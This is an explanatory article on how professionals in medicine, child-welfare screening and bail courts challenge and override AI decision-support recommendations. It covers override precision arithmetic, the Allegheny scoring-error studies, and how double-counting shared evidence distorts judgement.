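# Overriding AI recommendations in high-stakes work: how professionals challenge them, report missing context and improve the system

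## What it means to override an AI recommendation

Decision support is software that gives a professional an alert, a score, a suggested cause or a recommended action and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use it to warn of infections and drug interactions, and child-protection agencies use it to rank reports of abuse. Courts, control rooms and technical operations use similar tools. An override is a decision to act differently from what the system recommended. Most of the quantitative evidence on overrides comes from medicine and child welfare.

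Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, described one override in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026). An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's protocol required immediate intravenous fluids after a sepsis flag, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. He objected, the charge nurse repeated the instruction, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. In an Associated Press account of the case, published in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the patient received a slow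 infusion of fluids. The hospital declined to discuss the case, so both versions appear to rest on Hart's memory of it.

The woman may well have had sepsis. Hart rejected the protocol's treatment for flagged patients because of a fact that neither the flag nor the protocol took into account. Such a fact is missing context, meaning information relevant to the decision that the system did not receive, received wrongly or could not represent.

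### Three forms of decision support

A rule-based alert checks a few entries in a record against a preset condition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US agency that regulates medical devices, gives the example of software that flags low potassium or magnesium when a clinician prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. The software uses the prescription, the laboratory values and the limits set by the laboratory or clinician, and either shows a warning or shows nothing.

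A statistical risk score combines many pieces of data into one number, using weights estimated from past cases. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help hotline workers (call screeners) decide which reports of child maltreatment to send for investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an early version, which used county records on everyone connected with a report: demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would later place a child outside the home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. The software ranked each estimate on a scale from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of cases, and showed the highest score across both models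 and all the children in the report.

A score can also be based on records of what staff do. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* describes CONCERN, a hospital early-warning system that uses patterns in nurses' documentation to rate a patient's risk of deterioration as green, yellow or red every hour. Its developers had noticed that the fact that staff took a measurement at an odd hour, such as a white blood count at 2 a.m., was informative in itself.

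Language-model advice comes from a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to questions. The user types a question, and the user or the organisation can also supply documents. The reply might be a summary, a list of possible causes or a suggested treatment. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, one of the tools in the Scientific American article, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record.

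What counts as an override depends on the form of the recommendation, so anyone counting overrides first has to decide what was recommended. This is easy when an alert advises against a drug, because the clinician either prescribes the drug or does not. A risk score of 14 is not a recommendation until an organisation attaches an action to it. Allegheny County attached one to scores at the top of its scale. A placement score of 18 or more made investigation the default, and a call screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. A language model's answer may contain five suggestions, of which a physician accepts three.

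### Challenging, overriding, reporting and changing the system

Challenging a recommendation means questioning it and testing it against evidence, whether or not the professional then overrides it. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, challenged a sepsis alert and then complied with it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, she was sure that the algorithm had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account. She needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood that the protocol called for, although this could expose the patient to infection and extra cost.

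Professionals can also override a recommendation without challenging it. A prescriber who closes every drug interaction warning unread and prescribes as planned has overridden the warnings without checking whether any of them were right.

Reporting a problem means telling the people who maintain the system that something is wrong with it. The report may concern a single fact or an alert malfunction, in which an alert does not behave as intended because of faulty logic, data or design, or a change in the work around it. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), based on observations of and interviews with call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County, describes a field they can use to send feedback and questions to the tool's maintainers. A worker could follow a score and still use that field to point out an error in the family's data.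 Many systems also ask staff to explain an override by choosing a reason from a list or writing free text. This override reason works as a report only if it reaches somebody who can act on it.

The last of these acts, changing the system, means altering the data, the rule, the model or the protocol, or withdrawing the tool altogether. UC Davis Health tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, for about a year and decided not to adopt it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The hospital could make that decision without any nurse having overridden an alert. Hart's refusal may have protected one patient, but neither account mentions any change to the protocol for later dialysis patients.

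### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a system's output, or on its lack of output, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues specify that the person has failed to notice or consider that evidence. The FDA guidance and most of the research literature divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is a wrong action based on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, describes a possible case in which a clinician follows a model's advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made omission errors by letting dangerous prescriptions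 through when the software raised no alert.

Omission errors are harder to spot afterwards, because a missing alert leaves nothing on the screen to accept or reject and often no entry in the override log. Professionals who act when the system flags no concern are still overriding it. One Allegheny family received a low score, but workers sent the report for investigation because of what the caller had said about a visiting relative.

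Beebe noticed the evidence against the alert and weighed it, but she deferred to a rule, so her compliance differed from automation bias. A log of accepted alerts would record both in the same way, although better attention would have helped only with automation bias.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a system's advice even when following it would give better results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe forecasters who lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, and do so faster than they would with a human who made the same mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have studied automation bias mainly in diagnostic tasks, where a correct answer already exists and somebody could in principle find it. Research on aversion has concentrated on predictions about the future, such as sales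 or a defendant's return to court. Even a very good model will sometimes get these wrong, so its users have regular occasions to lose faith in it. A single refusal of good advice does not establish aversion, because the person may have had a sensible reason that turned out not to matter in that case.

### The four possible outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and staff follow it or override it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) supplies names for the four combinations.

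| | Staff follow the advice | Staff override the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct adherence: a patient with sepsis gets early treatment | Detrimental override: a patient with sepsis waits for treatment |
| The advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence: a patient receives a treatment that does harm | Corrective override: staff withhold the harmful treatment |

Three rates describe how well staff tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that staff override. The false override rate is the share of its correct recommendations that they override. Override precision is the share of overrides in which the system was wrong.

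Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Staff on one ward override 25 of them, 15 wrong and 10 right. Their catch rate is 15 out of 20 (75%), their false override rate is 10 out of 80 (12.5%), and their override precision is 15 out of 25 (60%). Staff on a second ward also override 25 recommendations but pick them at random. On average, they override 5 wrong ones and 20 right ones, so their catch rate and false override rate are both 25% and their precision is 20%. Both wards override a quarter of the recommendations, but only staff on the first do better than chance at telling wrong advice from right. Staff do no better than chance whenever their catch rate equals their false override rate.

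Researchers often call the first ward's behaviour appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Over-reliance is then accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

In the table, "follow" covers both a nurse who changed her mind because of an alert and one who would have done the same without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers therefore record people's own answers first and count how often they switch to the system's. Using the table also requires someone to establish whether the advice was right, and which question it was right about. Hart's sepsis flag, for example, could belong in the top row as a diagnosis and in the bottom row as a trigger for fluids.

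### Kinds of missing context

Information can go missing in at least five ways. Most of the examples below come from Allegheny County because Kawakami and colleagues observed the work there closely.

- Nobody recorded it. A patient may tell a physician aloud which treatment she prefers, an example from *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and the preference never enters her record. The way a patient walks or answers questions usually stays out of it too.
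- Somebody recorded it wrongly. One family's score appeared to be high mainly because the data included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Software can introduce the error as well, as when database queries behind the Allegheny score wrongly returned zeros.
- The record is out of date. A parent had a criminal history but a clean record for the past decade, and other signs of a new life. The call screener judged that the old entries no longer bore on the child's risk.
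- The fact lies outside the model's inputs. Call screeners hear the caller's whole story, including hints that separated parents are reporting each other out of spite. The model receives only a broad category such as "Parent/Child Conflict", even when the worker has typed the details into the report.
- The model does not represent the goal. The Allegheny score estimates the risk of particular adverse events over two years, whereas call screeners want to know above all whether the child is safe now. Perfect data would not close that gap.

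The remedy depends on the reason for the override. Staff can correct a wrong entry, but a developer has to add a field for a fact the system doesn't take as input, and a mismatch of goals may require a different model. Hart's case could fit more than one of these categories because neither published account makes clear whether the hospital's records already showed that the woman was on dialysis.

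Staff are often unsure what information the software has received. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) identifies this uncertainty as an obstacle to combining human knowledge with a model's output. One Allegheny call screener asked the visiting researchers whether they knew how the tool worked. A worker who wrongly assumes that the score already reflects a father's imprisonment will let a wrong score stand, while one who adjusts for a fact the model has already used will count it twice.

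### Why a right to override is weak evidence

Organisations that use decision support commonly leave the final decision to a person, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems. Allegheny County's human services department states that its call screeners always keep their discretion over how to use the risk score (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Such a statement describes what staff may do, but not how often they catch the system's errors.

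*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. They need causal power, which is the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the risk and how to avert it. They also need self-control, which covers both the freedom to decide and the attention to follow through, and fitting intentions, above all the wish to reduce the risk. A formal right to override gives a person at most part of the causal power they need. Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option" when a person only seems to have influence, for instance because a stop button does not work or the workplace ignores their actions by default. Hart knew the danger and wanted to prevent it, but the argument with the charge nurse ended only when somebody with more authority joined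 in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the intervention must be feasible at that moment, given the time, effort and cost it takes.

People who are allowed to override a recommendation may still choose not to. Some Allegheny workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement because they believed managers were watching how often they overrode it.

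Frequent overrides do not prove expert judgement either, as the ward that overrode at random shows. Checking outcomes is also inconclusive. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, proves that nobody can detect expert judgement from data on cases, actions and outcomes alone. Those data omit the private knowledge that may have influenced an adviser, so advisers who act on real insight and advisers who do not can leave identical records. The researchers instead examined the notes that advisers had written about their conversations with students.

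## When an override improves the decision

An override improves a decision when the recommendation is wrong and the person's alternative is right. Staff rarely know this at the time, so an organisation usually has to judge its overrides as a group, by whether they remove more errors than they add. For decisions with two options, it can work this out with a short calculation.

### The break-even calculation

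Suppose a professional must choose between two options, such as investigating a report of child maltreatment or closing it, and both possible mistakes are equally bad. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *a* the catch rate and *b* the false override rate. With only two options, overriding a recommendation always either corrects an error or creates one.

Errors then reach the final decision in two ways. In a share *e*(1 − *a*) of all cases, the system is wrong and staff follow it. In a share (1 − *e*)*b*, the system is right and staff override it. Adding the two gives:

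final error rate = *e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

If staff followed every recommendation, their error rate would be *e*. Overriding therefore helps only if the system errors that staff correct, *ea*, exceed the errors they add, (1 − *e*)*b*.

A hypothetical system makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 of them wrong. One team catches 60 of the 100 and wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 40 of the system's errors plus 45 new ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. Of the team's 105 overrides, 60 are right, which is an override precision of 57%. A second team also overrides 105 recommendations but catches only 15 wrong ones and rejects 90 correct ones. Its final error rate is 17.5%, well above the 10% it would have had with no overrides. The first two rows of the table show these teams, and the last two show what happens with a more accurate system.

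| System's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Override precision | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 57% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 10.5% | 14% | 17.5% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 6.1% | 20% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 2.2% | 55% | 1.8% |

The second team does better than chance at telling wrong advice from right, because its catch rate is higher than its false override rate, but its overrides still do more harm than good. A system that is wrong 10% of the time makes nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate for overriding to improve decisions overall. The second team's catch rate is only one and a half times its false override rate.

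For a system with a 2% error rate, the ratio has to exceed 49, so staff who catch 60% of its errors must keep their false override rate below about 1.2%. The first team's habits improved decisions with the weaker system but would nearly triple the error rate with the better one. Staff who keep overriding in the same way after a software upgrade may therefore start to make decisions worse.

The two teams differ in override precision. When there are two options and all errors are equally serious, overriding breaks even at a precision of 50%. The reduction in the error rate equals the override rate multiplied by (2 × precision − 1), so it can be calculated without knowing how often the system is wrong. Reviewing the overridden cases is enough to show whether overriding helped on balance, but finding the errors that staff missed also requires reviewing cases in which they followed the advice.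 Precision also matters to anyone considering retraining a model on staff overrides, because six out of seven of the second team's overrides would teach the model a mistake.

Different mistakes are seldom equally serious. Suppose an agency regards closing a report about a child in danger as four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. When the system recommends closing a report, a correct override prevents the more serious mistake and a wrong one causes the less serious mistake, so these overrides do more good than harm if more than one in five is right. When the system recommends investigating, the harms are reversed, and more than four in five overrides must be right. In general, the break-even precision (the share of overrides that must be right for good and harm to balance) equals the harm a wrong override causes, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm a correct override prevents.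 An agency applying this rule needs to measure precision separately for the two kinds of recommendation, because a single figure would mix overrides with very different thresholds.

Overriding is harder to justify when there are more than two options. A physician who correctly rejects a suggested diagnosis may settle on another wrong one. If only a share *r* of correct rejections leads to the right action, the gain shrinks from *ea* to *ear*, while the harm from false overrides stays the same.

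The error rate in these formulas is an average, and a person deciding a single case may have reason to think that it does not apply. A treatment protocol could be right for 98% of flagged patients and wrong for most of the few who have failing kidneys. For a nurse who has just seen a patient's dialysis catheter, the relevant error rate is the one among patients with dialysis catheters. If wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting the recommendation would do equal harm, overriding is the better choice whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right given everything the person knows, however accurate the system is overall. Whether professionals can recognise such cases is an empirical question.

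### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County accidentally gave its child-protection workers false risk scores, which researchers could hardly do as an experiment. From the family screening tool's launch in August 2016 until February 2019, faulty database queries gave it zeros in place of real values. The call screeners did not know this, but they still saw the true records in the county's data system and had spoken to the callers.

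De-Arteaga and colleagues reran the model on the correct inputs and compared the corrected scores with the ones workers had seen. Most of the scores workers saw were equal or close to the corrected ones, but some were far off. The researchers excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice to make in those cases. That left 11,802 reports.

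The workers did use the tool, and they chose different reports to investigate after its launch. Among reports with a corrected placement score of 18 or more, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%. The overall share stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many reports as its resources allow.

But they did not follow it blindly. When the shown placement score reached 18 and closing the report required a supervisor's approval, staff investigated 66% of reports and closed the other 34%. They investigated 57% of the reports that received this flag only because of the fault, so the catch rate for wrong flags was 43%. The false override rate for correct flags must have been somewhat under 34%, because that figure includes the wrong flags, which staff overrode more often.

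Those two rates are not far apart. If the corrected flag is taken as the truth and both kinds of error count equally, these overrides would have reduced errors only if about 40% or more of the flags had been wrong. That seems unlikely, because when the score shown to staff was high, the corrected score usually was too. But staff who closed a correctly flagged report were not necessarily mistaken. The flag marks a high predicted risk that a child will end up in care, whereas staff had to decide whether a particular call justified an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the county did not expect workers to follow the score in every case.

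The evidence is much stronger for scores that were too low. Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. When the corrected score called for the flag, staff investigated at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the placement score was more than 12 points too low. They therefore avoided many omission errors. Scores that were too high hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very top of the scale.

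The investigators' later findings are consistent with this. Among investigated reports in the 11 to 15 band, they opened a case for services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. Across all investigations, the share that led to no services fell from 63% before the tool was introduced to 56% afterwards.

These results have two limits. First, the study counts a score as "wrong" by comparing it with what the same model would have produced with better data, so it tests whether workers could catch errors caused by a data fault and gives little evidence on whether they could outperform a model that was working properly. Second, the decision to open a case is another official's judgement, not a direct measure of harm, and nobody can observe what investigators would have found in the reports that staff closed. In a later, longer paper that used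 regression analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues confirmed that staff overrode wrong scores in most cases, but also found a slight automation bias where closing a report needed a supervisor's approval.

#### What the workers knew

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that workers caught the errors because they could look at the call and the original records. The tool displayed only a number, with no explanation or list of inputs. A list might have exposed the zeros, but workers might also have trusted it and stopped opening the records.

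Fieldwork by Kawakami and colleagues supports the first part of this account. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, who based their decisions mainly on the details of the allegation and the situation behind it. In the cases of the jailed father and the visiting relative described earlier, such details suggested that one score was too high and the other too low. Until 2018 the model had no input for the type of allegation, so throughout the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, everything the caller alleged was potentially information the model lacked.

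Workers also asked why a pattern in the data had arisen. The model counts every earlier report about a family, and a series of them raises the family's score. A call screener has reason to discount the series after hearing that two separated parents keep reporting each other, or that a caller has misread another culture's habits. One supervisor had noticed that the tool tended to give high scores to families with many earlier reports. Knowing this is more useful than distrusting the score in general, because the supervisor can identify which high scores to question.

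The interviews cannot establish that these overrides were correct. Workers described cases they remembered, Kawakami and colleagues did not check what later happened to the children, and the fieldwork took place after the county had repaired the fault. The interviews do show how a worker's judgment could have been more accurate than the score, and the comparison of shown and corrected scores shows that workers as a group often acted as if their judgment was more accurate.

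#### Whether senior staff corrected more

The workers in the first study had mostly learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would be as good at spotting errors. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) studied this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using 28,736 reports handled by 76 call screeners between December 2016 and December 2019. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners had each handled at least 300, all after the launch. The other 49 were temporary or occasional staff.

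Senior screeners sent more reports for investigation than their colleagues at every score. They also followed the scores slightly less closely. Among reports with similar allegations and family characteristics, each additional point raised the chance of investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 points for junior ones.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether this independence helped, using the period for which both shown and corrected scores were available. Reports were investigated more often when the score shown was too low than when a score of the same size was correct, which suggests that screeners noticed the extra risk. Among reports without a mandatory flag, the difference in investigation rates was 13.8 points for senior screeners, 14.8 for junior screeners and 14.0 for temporary screeners, and these figures are statistically indistinguishable. Overestimated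 scores made no significant difference for any group. Among flagged reports, supervisors may have closed overestimated cases more readily when a senior screener had handled them, but the differences between the groups could easily have arisen by chance.

More experienced screeners therefore followed the score less closely but were not detectably better at correcting it. The comparison covers only 11 senior screeners, and supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could hide or create differences. Cheng and Chouldechova also note that they had no good record of actual maltreatment, so they studied patterns in decisions rather than the quality of those decisions. They could not tell whether senior screeners were right to investigate more often or troubled more families unnecessarily.

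All three groups corrected low scores far more than high ones. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may prefer an unnecessary investigation to a missed child, and that an overestimate may be harder to notice. The first explanation fits the calculation that weights the two errors unequally, in which an agency that fears missing children should accept low override precision when the system recommends closing a report. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland courts, where judges showed the reverse pattern, tending to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences and discount those that were too harsh. Staff in one setting may thus catch errors well in one direction and poorly in the other, and an average catch rate would hide the difference.

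### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

In American bail hearings, a judge decides whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. Many courts give judges a risk score and a recommendation based on it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how judges' overrides affected the rate of pretrial misconduct in a large mid-Atlantic city. Misconduct meant failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime.

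One difficulty is that a judge may override a recommendation to detain simply because she prefers to release more people, which reflects her values and doesn't show that she predicts poorly. The researchers therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct would have followed had the court released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. At a fixed release rate, a judge who overrides the algorithm releases some people it would detain and detains the same number it would release. These overrides reduce misconduct only if the people she releases commit less of it than those she detains would have.

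The other problem is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Angelova and colleagues compared how many defendants each judge released and how many of those then misbehaved, and extrapolated from the differences to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

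They found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase on the mean rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing overrides at random. By subtraction, roughly a fifth of the judges chose better than chance but still made the outcome worse, like the second team in the table. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

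The successful judges would be hard to pick out from a log, because both groups overrode at similar rates, in similar parts of the risk range and for defendants who looked alike on paper. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. To support this, they built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded information alone. The successful judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, so the other information they considered in the courtroom was useful. The remaining judges did worse than the predictions, so their additional information, or the way they used it, made their decisions less accurate.

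Some of the noise had identifiable sources. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and not enough to aggravating risk factors, which predicted a good deal. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable gain in safety. In a survey, they attached more importance than the successful judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

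The main estimates depend on extrapolating to detained defendants, although alternative methods gave similar results. The estimates also treat misconduct as the only outcome that matters. This is easier to defend for bail than for most professional decisions, because the law directs judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A call screener or a physician often has legitimate aims beyond what the software predicts, and a measure based only on the software's target would count decisions made for those aims as mistakes.

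The results from Allegheny County and the bail courts conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups had different tasks. The call screeners had a broken tool, and they could find its errors by reading records on their own screens. The bail judges had to predict future behaviour better than an algorithm that was working as designed, and no record could settle the question. People are more likely to succeed at spotting a wrong input than at forecasting better than a statistical model from the same facts.

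The bail results also do not imply that more compliance always produces better outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that judges became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before they faced re-election, yet pretrial misconduct hardly changed. When public scrutiny led judges to comply more, they apparently did not do so in the cases where their overrides had been causing harm.

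Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. They also cite a study of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in which many physicians did no better than chance when they departed from treatment guidelines. Another study they cite found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. The two medical studies concern written guidelines, not AI, but in both the person deciding had a general rule and extra knowledge of the case.

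Overrides can also change who bears the errors. In Kentucky, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode lenient recommendations for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found in their longer paper that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been under the algorithm alone. Overall override precision would not show either pattern, so it also needs to be calculated for each group.

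### Counting the same evidence twice

Medical imaging raises a further difficulty, because the person and the software often look at the same picture. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions about X-rays. Angelova and colleagues report that, on average, the predictions did not make a correct decision more likely unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) report in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that Agarwal and colleagues attributed the problem to radiologists giving the AI's advice too little weight compared with their own opinion and treating the two as independent, although both rested partly on the same image.

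Statisticians call the second habit correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters, using a hypothetical disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI system each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because healthy people are so numerous that most flags are false. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

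Now suppose that the physician and the system are reacting to the same shadow, so that they always flag the same patients. The second flag adds no information, so the chance of disease remains 6.5%. A physician who treats the second flag as an independent opinion will believe that disease is more than twelve times as likely as it is, and will probably start treatment.

#### When advice makes a person worse

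Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model. A person has to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the severity of an illness, and their loss is the square of the error. There are many small clues, of which the person has some and the system has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. At λ = 0 everything the system contributes is new, and at λ = 1 it repeats what the person knows.

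Let *k* be the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the strength of the person's own evidence and *s* the strength of the system's. Strength here means the inverse of variance, so stronger evidence scatters less around the truth. A person working alone has an expected loss of 1/(*k* + *h*). A person who adds the system's advice as though it were entirely independent has an expected loss of

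1/*T* + 2λ*s*/*T*², where *T* = *k* + *h* + *s*

The first term is what the loss would be if the two sets of clues really were separate. The second is the extra loss from overlap, which arises partly because repeated clues carry no new information and partly because the person counts them twice. Advice reduces the loss below what the person would have alone only if *s* is greater than (*k* + *h*)(2λ − 1).

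When the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so advice of any quality helps. Above one half, advice helps only if it is strong enough, and weaker advice does harm. For example, when *k* and *h* are 1 and *s* is 0.5, the person alone has a loss of 0.50. Advice with an overlap of 25% reduces the loss to 0.44, while equally strong advice with an overlap of 75% increases it to 0.52. Someone who knew about the 75% overlap and allowed for it correctly would have a loss of 0.49, slightly better than deciding alone. The advice contains useful information in every case, and the harm comes entirely from how the person combines it with their own information.

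In the model, a sufficiently strong system working alone does better than an assisted person who never learns to allow for overlap. When overlap is very high (above 75% when *k* and *h* are equal), the assisted person never does better than both the unassisted person and the system alone, so one of those two should decide alone. A person who allowed for overlap perfectly would always add something to the system's advice, as long as they had some evidence of their own. Amin and colleagues conclude that developers should train systems to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

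When a person combines their own judgment with the system's recommendation as if the two were independent, they count shared clues twice but clues that only one of them has just once. The facts that only the person knows, which could justify an override, therefore lose influence relative to the shared facts. For example, a call screener who reads a parent's old criminal record and then sees a high score based partly on that record may feel that two sources agree. The screener's evidence that the parent's life has changed, which the system lacks, then seems to contradict two independent sources, even though both draw on the same record.

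Double counting can also lead to bad overrides. A radiologist who gives a suspicious finding less weight because the image is blurred may think the system's estimate should be lowered too, and override it. If the software has already allowed for the blur, she has subtracted for it twice. In each case, the person needs to know which facts the recommendation already reflects, but call screeners in Allegheny County often had no way to find out.

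#### How well the model describes people

Amin and colleagues offer a theory with no new data, and one recent experiment casts some doubt on the behaviour the theory assumes. Kovach and colleagues showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI assistant then gave its own judgement, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

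On average, an "over 21" recommendation did not change the estimates of participants who already put the probability that somebody was over 21 above about 62%. If they had treated the advice as independent evidence, the assistant's agreement should have made them surer. Participants changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted a confident opinion. For the group as a whole, two other rules for revising beliefs described this behaviour better than the model with correlation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues had applied to radiologists.

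The participants were not professionals, the stakes were small, and the advice was a label with no probability attached. A radiologist who receives a numerical prediction may behave differently, and the earlier model did fit the radiologists' data better than several alternatives. Either way, anyone who double-counts shared evidence by treating it as independent will be overconfident. How often professionals do this, and in which kinds of work, is still unknown. The size of the overlap is also unknown, and Amin and colleagues list measuring it as future research.

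### What experience does and does not predict

Experience affects how people treat AI recommendations. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew on 16 interviews with people working in or studying medicine, law, journalism and public services. It found that professionals often put their own expertise ahead of an AI system's advice, partly because years of practice had given them context that models do not capture. In Allegheny County, senior screeners likewise followed the score less closely than junior screeners did.

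Even that relationship is not simple, because the temporary screeners, who used the tool least, followed the score about as loosely as the senior ones. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that confidence in one's own judgement and unfamiliarity with the tool might both reduce reliance on it, but they could not test this. Someone who often disagrees with a system may therefore be very experienced in the job or may have hardly used the system.

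Years of service did not predict accuracy in either of the two settings researchers studied. In Allegheny County, junior screeners, who had not built up a caseload before the tool arrived, raised their investigation rate for underestimated scores as much as senior screeners did. Bail judges who beat the algorithm and those who did worse had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations. The one notable difference in background was that the judges who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This is a correlation among judges in a single city, so it is a poor basis for choosing staff elsewhere.

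Everyone in the two studies was a trained professional or a working judge. The studies compare people with more and fewer years on the job, not professionals with novices, so they don't show that expertise is useless. A novice might not know that a father in prison matters, or where to look him up. Bail judges also rarely get clear feedback, because they never learn what the people they detained would have done. Additional years could teach people more in work where they soon find out whether they were right, but neither study tested this.

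The accuracy of an override seems to depend more on whether the person has relevant information that the system lacks, and weighs it correctly, than on their rank. A senior nurse may have excellent grounds for rejecting a fluid protocol for one patient and none for rejecting a drug warning for the next. It therefore makes more sense for an organisation to estimate how often overrides are correct for each type of recommendation and reason than to trust them by rank.

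Estimating how often one person's overrides are right requires many cases. If 12 of someone's last 21 overrides were right (57%), the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 78%, which is too wide to tell whether that person's overrides help or do harm.

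## Checking an AI-suggested cause or recommendation before acting on it

A professional who doubts a recommendation can often test it by using a second instrument, checking the original record or making a phone call. The steps below put such tests in a workable order, based on ordinary diagnostic practice and research on decision support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence in a trial.

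1. Write down your own view before reading the system's. A few words on the likely cause and the reasons for it are enough. If an alert has already named a cause, write down what you knew before it arrived. When consulting a language model, leave your view out of the question, because models can drift towards an opinion the user has stated.
2. Find out what data the system used and when it received them. Ask what has changed since then, and whether the developers intended the system for this kind of case.
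3. Name at least one rival cause that would produce the same signs. Faulty data should always be among the candidates.
4. Choose an observation that would come out differently under the rival causes, and decide in advance which result would change your mind.
5. Make that observation, if possible from a source the system did not use.
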